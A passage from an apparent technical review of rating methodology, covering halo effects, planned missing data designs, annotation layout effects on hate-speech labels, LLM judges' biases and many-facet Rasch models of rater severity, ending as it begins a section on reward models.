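Ito and Kashima also tried to remove the halo effect statistically. Their basic model describes a rating as a sum:

rating = t + q + b + c + noise

Here t is the general quality of the text, q is how much better or worse the text is on this attribute than its general quality, b is the worker's leniency, and c is how generously workers rate this attribute. The noise differs for every rating.

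The extended model replaces t + b with μ, one worker's impression of one text:

rating = μ + q + c + noise

The impression μ is normally distributed with mean t + b and variance 1. A worker can therefore like a text more than expected from its quality and the worker's usual leniency, which raises all five ratings together.

The extra term makes five ratings from one worker a less precise measure of t. Suppose the noise has variance 0.5 and the other terms are known. In the basic model, the average of the five ratings measures t with a variance of 0.5/5 = 0.1. In the extended model, all five ratings contain the same impression, so averaging does not reduce its variance of 1, and the total variance is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. One enthusiastic worker therefore has much less influence on the estimate, and the analyst needs more workers to be confident about a text.

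Another version gives the noise the same variance for every attribute, to account for workers whose ratings all vary by the same small amount. The researchers tested each change alone and both together.

They estimated quality from the combined ratings of 5 to 10 workers and checked how well the estimates ranked the texts, using the average of the 100 separate ratings as the truth. With both changes, the estimate of general quality beat the basic model at all six group sizes for reviews and at five of the six for profiles. With 10 workers, the rank correlation with the truth rose from 0.31 to 0.60 for reviews and from 0.74 to 0.82 for profiles.

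The results for individual attributes were much less consistent. Five attributes and six group sizes give 30 comparisons for each kind of text. Adding the impression term alone improved the ranking in 26 of the 30 for reviews, but in only 17 for profiles. Making both changes improved it in 21 for reviews and 10 for profiles. For profiles rated by 10 workers, the model with both changes ranked organization better than the basic model did (0.75 versus 0.55) but ranked the overall rating worse (0.38 versus 0.58).

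The estimates were also unstable. For reviews, the basic model's correlation for general quality was 0.64 with 7 workers and 0.31 with 10, although more workers should raise it. The researchers drew each group from the 19 people who had rated every review, or the 23 who had rated every profile, so the results depend on a few individuals. They did not test a plain average of the ratings, so it is unclear whether any of the models improves on one.

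The results may be uneven partly because μ moves all five attributes by the same amount. Bad spelling might lower a worker's opinion of readability a lot and of organization hardly at all, which the model can't represent. The model also assumes that workers' impressions scatter around the true quality, so if a confident tone impresses nearly everyone, the model will count the tone as quality.

### What halo does to imputation

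Halo is a particular problem for planned missing data designs because imputation uses the correlations between attributes to fill the gaps. Suppose accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1 and their true correlation is 0.4, which is realistic for text. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found correlations of 0.5 or less for most pairs of attributes in human ratings, though these may already include some halo. Now suppose each rater's impression of an answer, which has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to the answer's real quality, is added to both ratings.

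The impression adds 0.5 to the variance of each rating and 0.5 to their covariance. The observed correlation is then

(0.4 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.6

In the three-form example with 1,200 rating occasions, accuracy is on every form and clarity is on two of the three. The table shows what happens to the estimated average for clarity if accuracy is the only predictor.

| | No halo | Halo |
|---|---|---|
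| Variance of a rating | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of accuracy and clarity | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Variance in clarity that accuracy predicts | 16% | 36% |
| Effective sample size from 800 ratings | 845 | 909 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.034 | 0.041 |

Halo makes the average less precise, even though it increases the design's effective sample size. The 909 ratings reflect the raters' impressions as well as the quality of the answers, so they are equivalent to only 909/1.5 = 606 ratings without halo. A developer who runs a pilot to see how well the attributes predict each other could conclude from such figures that short forms lose almost no precision.

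The filled-in values for single answers are further off. If an answer's accuracy rating is 2 points above average, the imputation model predicts a clarity rating 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points above average, but the best guess about its real clarity is only 0.4/1.5 × 2 = 0.53 points above average. The difference comes from the rater's impression, which the imputation has copied from one attribute to the other. In the completed table, accurate answers therefore look clearer than they are, and the attributes look more alike than they are. A reward model trained on that table would learn to treat them as more alike.

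Multiple imputation correctly reproduces the ratings that people would have given on the full form, including the halo effect. The error is in treating those ratings as measurements of separate qualities. Asking about fewer attributes per form does not solve this unless each form has only one, and then joint coverage is zero because no two attributes are rated on the same form.

Using different raters for accuracy and clarity can help because their impressions are then separate, which lowers the covariance of the ratings from 0.9 to 0.4. Correlating the two ratings would give 0.4/1.5 = 0.27, which is too low because each rater's impression still adds to the variance of their ratings. When two people rate the same attribute, the covariance of their ratings is 1, the true variance, and dividing 0.4 by 1 gives the correct correlation of 0.4. A developer can make this correction if some answers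 have at least two raters whose forms include the same attributes. The correction removes only impressions that differ between raters. If a confident tone raises every rater's scores, its effect will remain in the covariance.

### LLM judges

Developers can use a language model as the rater to try to avoid these problems. An LLM judge doesn't get tired, and asking it about each attribute in a separate call costs little compared with paying people to read a text five times. But when it gives several scores in one response, they can influence each other more directly than a person's scores do. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and everything it has already written, including earlier scores, affects what comes next.

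Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on four attributes in one output. Its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article's facts correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-4 hardly distinguished the two attributes, but this doesn't show that the shared output was the cause, because its scores were compared with people's and not with scores it gave separately. A more direct test varied the order of the attributes. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a rank correlation with the experts' of 0.400 when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last. Earlier scores did influence later ones, but the loss of accuracy was modest.

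Newer models have the problem too. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared joint and separate judgements on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist for each. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the two methods agreed on 89% of single criteria, but a conversation could have up to ten, and they agreed on every criterion for only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs of the same method agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain the difference. On another dataset, where the model gave scores from 0 to 4, the average difference between its joint and separate scores grew from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. For human raters, Ito and Kashima compared only one attribute with five, so there is no similar estimate of how much less halo a form with four attributes would produce than one with eight.

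Separate calls do not remove halo completely. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) took texts with the same human score on one attribute and split them by how different their other attributes were. A judge that scores each attribute on its own merits should do equally well on both halves. When GPT-5.4 mini scored news summaries one attribute at a time, its correlation with human scores was on average 0.20 lower for texts with uneven qualities. Telling three other models not to let other attributes influence the score changed the average gap by no more than 0.003. Human raters agreed with each other equally well on both halves, which makes them a less likely source of the gap, but this check would not reveal a halo they all shared.

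*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of models with people. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five skills, three times each. To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from essay quality, rater severity and skill difficulty. If a rater judges each skill separately, the parts of the five scores that the statistical model doesn't explain should be nearly unrelated. Their average correlation, the residual halo, was 0.264 across the twelve models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

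Sunkavalli first compared this with trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the models seemed to have as much halo as people, or more. But the models and the people had scored different essays on different scales. Sunkavalli then had models score the English essays too, and analysed their scores together with the human raters' scores.

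| Residual halo on the English essays | Models (range) | Models (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the second comparison, the people showed a stronger halo effect than most of the models. Sunkavalli considers the first comparison superseded and the question still open, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan.

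The human scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59. This is likely because each analysis estimates an essay's quality from the raters it includes. When the only raters are two humans, any impression they share counts as quality rather than halo. With eleven models in the analysis, quality is mostly what the models agree on. If a person then likes an essay more or less than the models do, the difference affects all of that person's scores for the essay and counts as halo. Sunkavalli therefore warns that halo values from studies with different calibrations or scoring instruments cannot be compared.

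A comparison within one study avoids most of this difficulty. Six of the cheaper models rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each skill, and their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls are already a common precaution against halo. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used them for their main results and note that the cost rises much less than the number of calls does. The paper's main conclusions stayed the same when the models judged all the criteria at once.

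## Hate speech and offensive language labelled on one screen or two

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) assigned raters to layouts at random, which Ito and Kashima did not do. They asked about two yes/no attributes of tweets, hate speech and offensive language, and varied only how the form presented them.

The labellers were 917 people in the US recruited through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, all in the same layout. In each of the five layouts, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets. A tutorial defined both attributes and explained that a tweet could have both.

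| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

In the two-pass layouts, people labelled all their tweets for one attribute, then went through the same tweets again for the other.

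The largest differences are too big to be due to chance. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with similar tweets, in which differences between raters explained 3% of the variability in labels. If the same is true here, the difference between two layouts has a standard error of about one percentage point. The 6.7-point gap for hate speech is much larger than that. The 1.4-point gap between the two orders of the two-screen layout could be due to chance, although Kern and colleagues report it as significant.

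The effects are probably smaller for ordinary tweets. Kern and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases, and earlier raters had disagreed about 64% of the sample.

In every layout, people labelled both attributes, whereas a planned missing data design would leave one out. The closest case is the first pass of a two-pass layout, when people had read both definitions but were answering only one question. These first passes produced the highest shares in the table, 33.5% for hate speech and 59.0% for offensive language, both about seven points above the one-screen layout.

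### Why the layouts might differ

Besides using a single screen, the one-screen layout differed from the others by listing the options with hate speech at the top, and some people may have ticked one option and moved on. Seeing both options together may also have led people to look for differences and decide that a tweet was one or the other. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and write that they should have included a sixth layout with the list reversed.

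In the two-pass layouts, people applied each label less often when it came second. Fatigue could be the reason. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that people became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. But people on a second pass had already judged the same tweets, which may also have influenced them.

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reported the earlier experiment, which also found differences between layouts. Its 1,007 raters labelled 20 tweets. They labelled 41.3% as hate speech when choosing one category on a single screen, 46.6% when a separate hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. However, raters who started with offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they had labelled the tweet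 offensive. They couldn't label a tweet as hateful but not offensive, and they could skip a question by answering no. The seven-point difference between the two orders may therefore be partly due to the skipped question rather than the order.

The order of the tweets also affected the labels. People labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets, but only 33% of the time after more hateful ones. Beck recommends showing items in random order for this reason.

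### Agreement between layouts and the effect on classifiers

Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60. Values this low are partly to be expected, because the layouts had different raters and a majority of three people is unreliable even when the layout stays the same.

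The results for offensive language are more informative because labels from the one-screen layout agreed less with those from the other layouts. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the one-screen layout and each of the other four, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 between pairs of those four. All these comparisons involve different raters, so the lower agreement probably reflects the layout.

Kern and colleagues then used BERT, an older language model, to train separate classifiers on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. On test labels from all five layouts, classifiers of offensive language scored 0.772 when trained on one-screen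 labels and 0.792 to 0.802 when trained on labels from the other four layouts. For hate speech, scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704.

Kern and colleagues found that classifiers did no better on test labels from the layout that produced their training labels than on labels from other layouts. A possible reason is that the layout changes how many tweets people label as hateful or offensive more than it changes which tweets they consider worst. Scores did depend partly on the layout of the test labels. Classifiers of offensive language scored lower than average on one-screen labels, and classifiers of hate speech scored highest on them.

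The layout also affected the classifiers' predictions. For offensive language, alpha between the one-screen classifier's predictions and those of the other four was 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four. Training averages out some of the disagreement between individual raters, but it can't remove a shift that affects all of them.

### What random assignment does not fix

In a planned missing data design, let Y(f) be the rating that a rating occasion would produce on form f. If a developer assigns forms at random, the average rating on each form is an unbiased estimate of the average of Y(f) across all occasions, so the missing ratings cause no bias. But random assignment doesn't make Y(1) equal to Y(2), and if they differ, the two forms measure slightly different things.

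Suppose raters would call 30% of a chatbot's answers rude if politeness were the only attribute on the form, but 35% rude on the form the developer uses. The developer wants the 30% figure. The table shows what happens as the number of independent ratings grows.

| Ratings | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) | Chance that the 95% interval contains 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 82% |
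| 400 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | about 0% |

More ratings make the developer more confident in the estimate, but the total error (root mean square error) never falls below the five-point bias.

If each form appears on half of the occasions, the pooled estimate is 32.5%, which matches neither form's rate. The shift cancels out when the developer compares two chatbots with the same mix of forms, if it is equally large for both. But if one chatbot has 80% of its ratings on the 35% form and the other has 20%, they will appear to differ by three points (34% versus 31%) even if they are equally polite. Developers should therefore randomize forms separately within each chatbot's ratings, and again for each new batch.

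Multiple imputation copies the shift into the filled-in ratings, as it does with halo.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to show the attributes in random order, so that the same attribute doesn't always come last. A developer who records the order can also estimate how much position matters. Random order averages the effects of position instead of removing them, and it does not address the effect of having other attributes on the form. Raters may also work more slowly when the questions keep moving. Giving each rater one random order for the whole task would reduce this problem, but it would make position effects harder to distinguish from differences between raters.

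Balanced pairing of blocks, as in PISA's test booklets, ensures that no attribute always appears with the same set of other attributes. It also lets a developer check for context effects. In a three-form design, the developer can compare the ratings of an attribute in block A on form XAB with those on form XAC. With 1,200 occasions, each form gets 400 ratings, which gives only about a 33% chance of detecting a shift from 30% to 35%. An 80% chance takes about 1,370 ratings per form, or 4,100 occasions in total. Rating the same answers on both forms would reduce this number. The comparison can't measure the effect of X, which is on every form, or of the form's length, which never varies.

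The developer can also add a form indicator, a variable recording which form the rater saw, to the statistical model. This adjusts the ratings to what they would have been on one chosen form. Since a form may affect each attribute differently, the model needs separate adjustments for each attribute. With three attributes in X and nine in the other blocks, that makes 15 adjustments: two for each attribute in X, which appears on three forms, and one for each of the others, which appear on two. The model can't estimate how form XAC would have affected an attribute in B, because nobody rates B on that form. If each rater uses only one form throughout, as in Kern and colleagues' experiment, the precision of the adjustments depends more on the number of raters than on the number of ratings.

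To compare the short forms with other ways of asking, the developer needs a random subsample rated on a different form, which could show all the attributes together or only one at a time. Rating attributes one at a time shows how much the other attributes on the short form influence each score, but it takes longer because someone has to read the answer again for each attribute. If reading takes three minutes and each rating 15 seconds, rating 12 attributes takes six minutes per answer on a full form and 39 minutes one at a time. For 300 answers, that is 30 hours or 195 hours. The full form also provides joint ratings of every pair of attributes, but its ratings include any fatigue and halo effect that a long form causes.

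A small subsample gives a rough correction. Suppose raters judge the politeness of 300 answers both on the short form and on its own, and a quarter of the yes/no ratings differ between the two. The standard error of the estimated shift is then about 2.9 points. If the true shift is five points, correcting 10,000 short-form ratings reduces the typical error from 5.0 to 2.9 points. If there is no shift, the same correction raises the error from 0.5 to 2.9 points. The subsample is therefore most useful for detecting large shifts, unless the developer can make it much bigger.

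None of these remedies can show which form gives the true rating. The subsample might show that raters call 30% of answers rude when politeness is the only attribute and 35% on the short form. The difference could arise because the other attributes drew raters' attention to rudeness they would otherwise have missed, or because raters carried over annoyance about something else. Higher agreement between raters would not show which form is right either, because a form can bias all raters in the same direction.

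Choosing between forms requires information from outside the ratings. For factual accuracy, a developer could plant known errors and see which form helps raters find more of them without raising false alarms. For politeness or offensiveness, there may be no correct answers to check against. Kern and colleagues think different layouts may be equally valid, and don't recommend any of the five. They suggest varying the layout when collecting labels, which at least keeps a dataset from depending on a single one. A developer who needs one figure to compare over time is probably better off choosing a reference form for practical reasons and reporting it with the results.

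### The same design choices with LLM annotators

These choices affect language models' labels too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets with 12 versions of the task. The models gave both labels together, in either order, or one at a time. Each prompt contained one tweet or six, with or without a question about the model's confidence.

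A model's labels had a median agreement of 0.91 when the researchers repeated the same version, and 0.76 between different versions. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and version.

In the versions without confidence scores, the models' shares varied 1.4 times as much as across the five human layouts for offensive language, and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. Half of those versions put six tweets in one prompt, and no human layout did anything similar, so this does not quite show that models are more sensitive than people. The effect of asking for both labels together is a more direct comparison. It lowered the share that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points on average.

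The effect of asking for both labels together also differed between models. Compared with asking for them separately, asking for both with offensive language first raised the share of items labelled hate speech by 11.7 points for Mistral Large 3 and lowered it by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini. Developers therefore have to test the model they use and can't rely on experiments with people or other models.

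For offensive language, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of ±1.5 points with 3,000 tweets. Including the variation between runs and between versions of the task widens it to ±11.1 points. As with human raters, labelling more items would barely narrow this interval, because it reduces only the sampling error.

The order of attributes can affect a model's scores even when the prompt is otherwise the same. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models score stories on six attributes and news summaries on four. Position significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests, and the largest change in an attribute's average was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. In half of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, averaging scores over 8 or 12 different orders improved the correlation with human ratings more than repeating one order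 as many times. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Repeating a prompt in several orders is much easier with a model than with people, who would remember the text.

In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, three newer models changed 12% to 24% of their verdicts when they judged all criteria together instead of one at a time. Repeating the joint request on a sample changed only 7% to 14% of verdicts. Accuracy against human labels mostly stayed about the same. Only two of 27 differences in accuracy remained significant after the main correction for multiple tests, and both favoured judging the criteria together. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Judging attributes separately can therefore change many individual ratings without making them more accurate on average, although the human labels also came from forms with their own layouts.

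Some attributes are probably less sensitive than others. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed a model's labels much less when the task was to identify misinformation, which has known answers. Kern and colleagues cite a similar finding from surveys, where opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual questions. If the same is true of rating forms, a developer with a limited budget for comparison subsamples should spend it on attributes like politeness and offensiveness before factual accuracy.

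## The Measuring Hate Speech corpus: separating raters from what they rate

Survey respondents describe themselves, so a split survey is missing only the answers to questions each person wasn't asked. In human feedback, each rater also judges only a small share of the items, so that rater's scores for the rest are missing too. If a harsh rater happens to get one form, the items look worse on that form's attributes than they are.

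Suppose 12 raters differ in severity with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each uses only one of three forms, with four raters per form. Differences in severity alone would then typically make the averages on two forms differ by about 0.35 points (0.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4)), however many items the raters rate. If each rater instead rotates through all three forms, this difference disappears because a rater's severity affects every form equally. But some items will still get harsher raters than others.

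Differences in severity would not matter if everyone rated everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative work in teams, four raters scored all 148 submissions. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, yet adjusting for severity left the teams' scores unchanged relative to each other, because every team had the same four raters. A developer with thousands of items can't have every rater score all of them, and has to estimate severity from sets of items that only partly overlap.

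### Ten questions and a network of raters

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a large example of this approach. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built it to place comments on a continuous scale, from support for a group to calls for genocide, and describe how in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report that 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, answering up to ten questions about each. The last column gives each question's estimated difficulty, which is higher if fewer comments have the quality being rated.

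| Question | What it asks about the comment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative is it? | −2.62 |
| Respect | How disrespectful is it to the group? | −2.26 |
| Attack or defence | Does it attack the group? | −1.10 |
| Insult | Is it insulting? | −0.94 |
| Status | Does it call the group inferior? | −0.51 |
| Dehumanization | Does it dehumanize the group? | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | Is it humiliating? | 0.63 |
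| Hate speech | Is it hate speech, by a given definition? | 0.86 |
| Violence | Does it call for violence? | 2.22 |
| Genocide | Does it call for mass killing? | 3.11 |

Each rater got 20 ordinary comments and six reference comments, which the researchers had chosen as clear examples of different levels of hate speech. The software sorted the ordinary comments into groups of four, ranging from mild to hateful, and assigned each group to four raters at random. Each rater therefore shared each of their five groups with three other raters, and had ordinary comments in common with at most 15 other people.

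The reference comments, which each received between 500 and 1,200 ratings, provided most of the direct links between raters. If the software drew one of ten reference comments at each of six levels, any two raters had a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of sharing at least one.

Kennedy and colleagues checked that all raters and comments formed a single network, in which any two points were at most six links apart and 3.6 on average. If each link joins a rater to a comment, four links connect two raters who each share a comment with a third. This linking took up 23% of the raters' ratings, which went to reference comments.

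The median rater took 49 minutes, or just under two minutes per comment. Comments had at most 600 characters, so most of that time probably went into answering questions. Shorter forms would save more time here than with long chatbot answers.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre developed in the late 1980s, adds raters to the kind of item response model that PISA uses. For two adjacent answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it gives the log-odds of the higher one:

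log(P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the comment's level of hatefulness, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to answer k. All four are on the same scale, so one unit of severity has the same effect as one unit of difficulty.

If the questions were yes/no and the threshold were zero, a rater of average severity (α = 0) judging a comment with θ = 2 would say yes to dehumanization with log-odds of 2 − 0.61 = 1.39, or a probability of 80%. For genocide, the probability would be 25%. For a rater with α = 1, the probabilities would be 60% for dehumanization and 11% for genocide.

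A "severe" rater in this corpus rarely calls comments hateful. The term comes from exam marking, where severe examiners give low marks. Here low ratings mean less hatred, so a severe rater is more tolerant of the comments.

### Comparing raters who share no items

Overlap lets the model compare two raters who never judged the same item. In this made-up example, each rating is the answer's quality minus the rater's severity, with no noise.

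| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Ben | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | – | 3 | 4 | – |

Carla scored answer 2 one point lower than Anna did, and answer 3 one point higher than Ben did, so Ben is two points more severe than Anna. On Anna's scale, the four answers would score 5, 4, 5 and 4. Plain averages would give 5, 3.5, 3.5 and 2, which makes answer 4 look much worse than answer 2, although the two are equally good.

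Without Carla, we can't separate Ben's severity from the quality of the answers he rated. He could be two points harsher than Anna, or he could be just as harsh but have rated answers that are two points worse. Adding the same number to both his severity and the quality of those answers leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so more ratings of the same answers by the same two people would not help.

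The developer could still make progress by assuming that Anna's and Ben's sets of answers are about equally good, which is reasonable if the software assigned the answers at random. With 100 answers each and a standard deviation in quality of 1 point, the sets' average quality would typically differ by about 0.14 points, which may be acceptable. But the developer can't rely on this assumption if Anna and Ben rate answers in different languages or from different chatbots.

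Real ratings are noisy, so comparing raters through a single shared answer is unreliable. The comparison of Ben with Anna uses four ratings, and if the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.7, the result is typically off by 1.4 points. With 40 shared answers on each side, that falls to 0.22. Each further rater in the chain adds error, so it helps to have reference items that many people rate.

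Skipping some attributes by design weakens the links further if raters are strict about some attributes and lenient about others, because each attribute then needs its own network of links. In a three-form design with forms drawn independently, two raters who rate the same answer both score a given attribute in block A only 4/9 of the time. Using the full form for the reference items avoids this loss.

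### Careless raters and answers that did not fit

Raters in the corpus differed a lot in severity. The reliability of the severity estimates was 0.94, so estimation error accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the estimates.

Subtracting severity helps only with raters who are consistently strict or lenient. Kennedy and colleagues looked for careless raters using a fit statistic that is near 1 when a rater's answers are about as random as the model expects. They excluded raters who scored above 1.9, whose answers were too erratic, and those below 0.37, who may have favoured certain answers regardless of the comment.

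They also excluded raters who rarely reported that a comment was about an identity group, such as a religion or gender. Most raters reported this for about 19 of their 26 comments, but a second cluster did so for only about one, although at least six comments in every batch were about such a group. Answering "none of the above" let raters skip most of the remaining questions, which probably explains the cluster. The resulting gaps look like planned missing data, even though the raters caused them.

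Further checks, such as on location and speed, brought the share of raters excluded to 31.6%. Sachdeva and colleagues give a different final count of raters (8,472 instead of 7,619) and report that 39,565 comments remained, 21% fewer than at the start. If a developer plans only the minimum overlap, exclusions like these could remove essential links.

All ten questions passed the test of fit in the final analysis, with fit statistics from 0.85 to 1.19, within the usual limits of 0.7 and 1.3. However, raters did not distinguish consistently between answer options such as "agree" and "strongly agree", so the researchers merged some of them. The reference comments for hostility and dehumanization had similar average scores, as did those for violence and genocide.

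### Do ten questions measure one thing?

The model assumes that each comment has a single level of hatefulness and that the questions differ only in difficulty. This is plausible for this corpus because all the questions correlate positively, from 0.31 to 0.93, and their difficulties follow the order the researchers expected.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Before the final test, the researchers removed poorly fitting raters and merged answers, which improves the fit. They also deliberately sampled comments from across the range of hatefulness, which raises the correlations, as halo would.

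Halo also makes the scores seem more precise than they are, because a rater's overall impression of a comment affects all ten answers, and averaging them does not remove it. The reliability reported for the comments, also 0.94, is therefore probably too high. Kennedy and colleagues say that a model that allows for this dependence would estimate reliability more accurately.

A single dimension would be a much worse assumption for accuracy and warmth. Suppose the same raters rate one chatbot answer 5 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and another 1 for accuracy and 5 for warmth. A Rasch model estimates quality from the total alone, so both answers get the same estimate. Planned gaps make this worse, because if the form asked only about warmth, the model would give a warm answer a high quality estimate and predict a high accuracy rating for it.

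Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, point out that psychometricians routinely test for a single dimension first, because a combined score isn't meaningful without one. Some work on AI outputs nevertheless puts different attributes on one scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives each summary one level of quality and lets the attributes differ only in how hard it is to get a high score. An alternative is to give each item a separate level for every attribute. *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (2025) cites a multidimensional model of this kind, which Uto published in 2021 for scoring rubrics.

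*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also used a single scale for 15 raters' scores of news summaries on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models and people. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, but two models trained with human feedback ranked above it after adjustment for rater effects.

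That change is surprising, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so their severity should largely cancel out. The researchers could not estimate a joint model that included the source, so they fitted a separate model to each source. Scores from separate models are comparable only if they are fixed to a common scale, and the new ranking may partly reflect differences between the fits.

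### When severity is not one number

A single α per rater is also a simplification. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that in standard models, a rater is equally strict with everyone and does not change during the work. Raters may also disagree about what they are measuring. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts annotators into clusters and gives each cluster its own scale for how racist a text is. If two clusters rank the texts differently, subtracting severity can't reconcile them.

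Language models also differ in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the corpus's ten questions to nine models and used 70 reference comments to place them on the human raters' scale. All nine were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Estimates ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Given the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

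But how the models differed from people depended on the question. The models applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily, but applied labels for dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily. About 88% of both people and models labeled one comment about disabled people a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models labeled it a call for genocide. Subtracting one severity value per model would not remove these differences. In total, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted.

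The form also affected the models' severity. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe. Asking the questions one at a time changed the severity of six models by at most 0.18, but changed MiniMax M2.5's by 0.63. A developer who uses LLM judges on several forms should therefore estimate each judge's severity separately for each form and attribute.

### Item, rater and situation

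Chew and colleagues attribute labelling error to the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and situational factors such as tiredness or distraction. They also allow for stable differences between raters in what they consider the right answer for a particular item, which are not errors if the task is subjective.

They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same people judged whether the pooled labels and explanations were valid, without knowing who had given them.

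| Standard deviation (log-odds) | Error = differing from the consensus | Error = later rejecting one's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Between raters | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Between the two rounds | 0.22 | – |

Error depended mostly on the item when measured against the consensus, but almost entirely on the rater when measured against people's own later judgement. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. With only four people, however, the estimates for raters are very uncertain, and one person who often rejected their own labels could account for much of the 1.19.

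The parts are hard to separate when few people rate each item and nobody rates anything twice. If a rater gives an answer an unexpectedly low score for politeness, the developer can't tell whether the rater has a lasting opinion of that answer or was just in a bad mood that day. A planned missing data design usually spreads ratings thinly, so the developer would need some raters to judge a few items again on another day, using the same form.

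## Sparrow and ArmoRM: reward models trained on partial ratings

Kennedy and colleagues used people's ratings of each comment to estimate how hateful it was. A reward model also has to score text that nobody has rated. A reward model is usually a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a number instead of text. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model does the scoring because people could not rate answers fast enough.

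Many reward models learn from comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, A and B, and the model learns scores r for them such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

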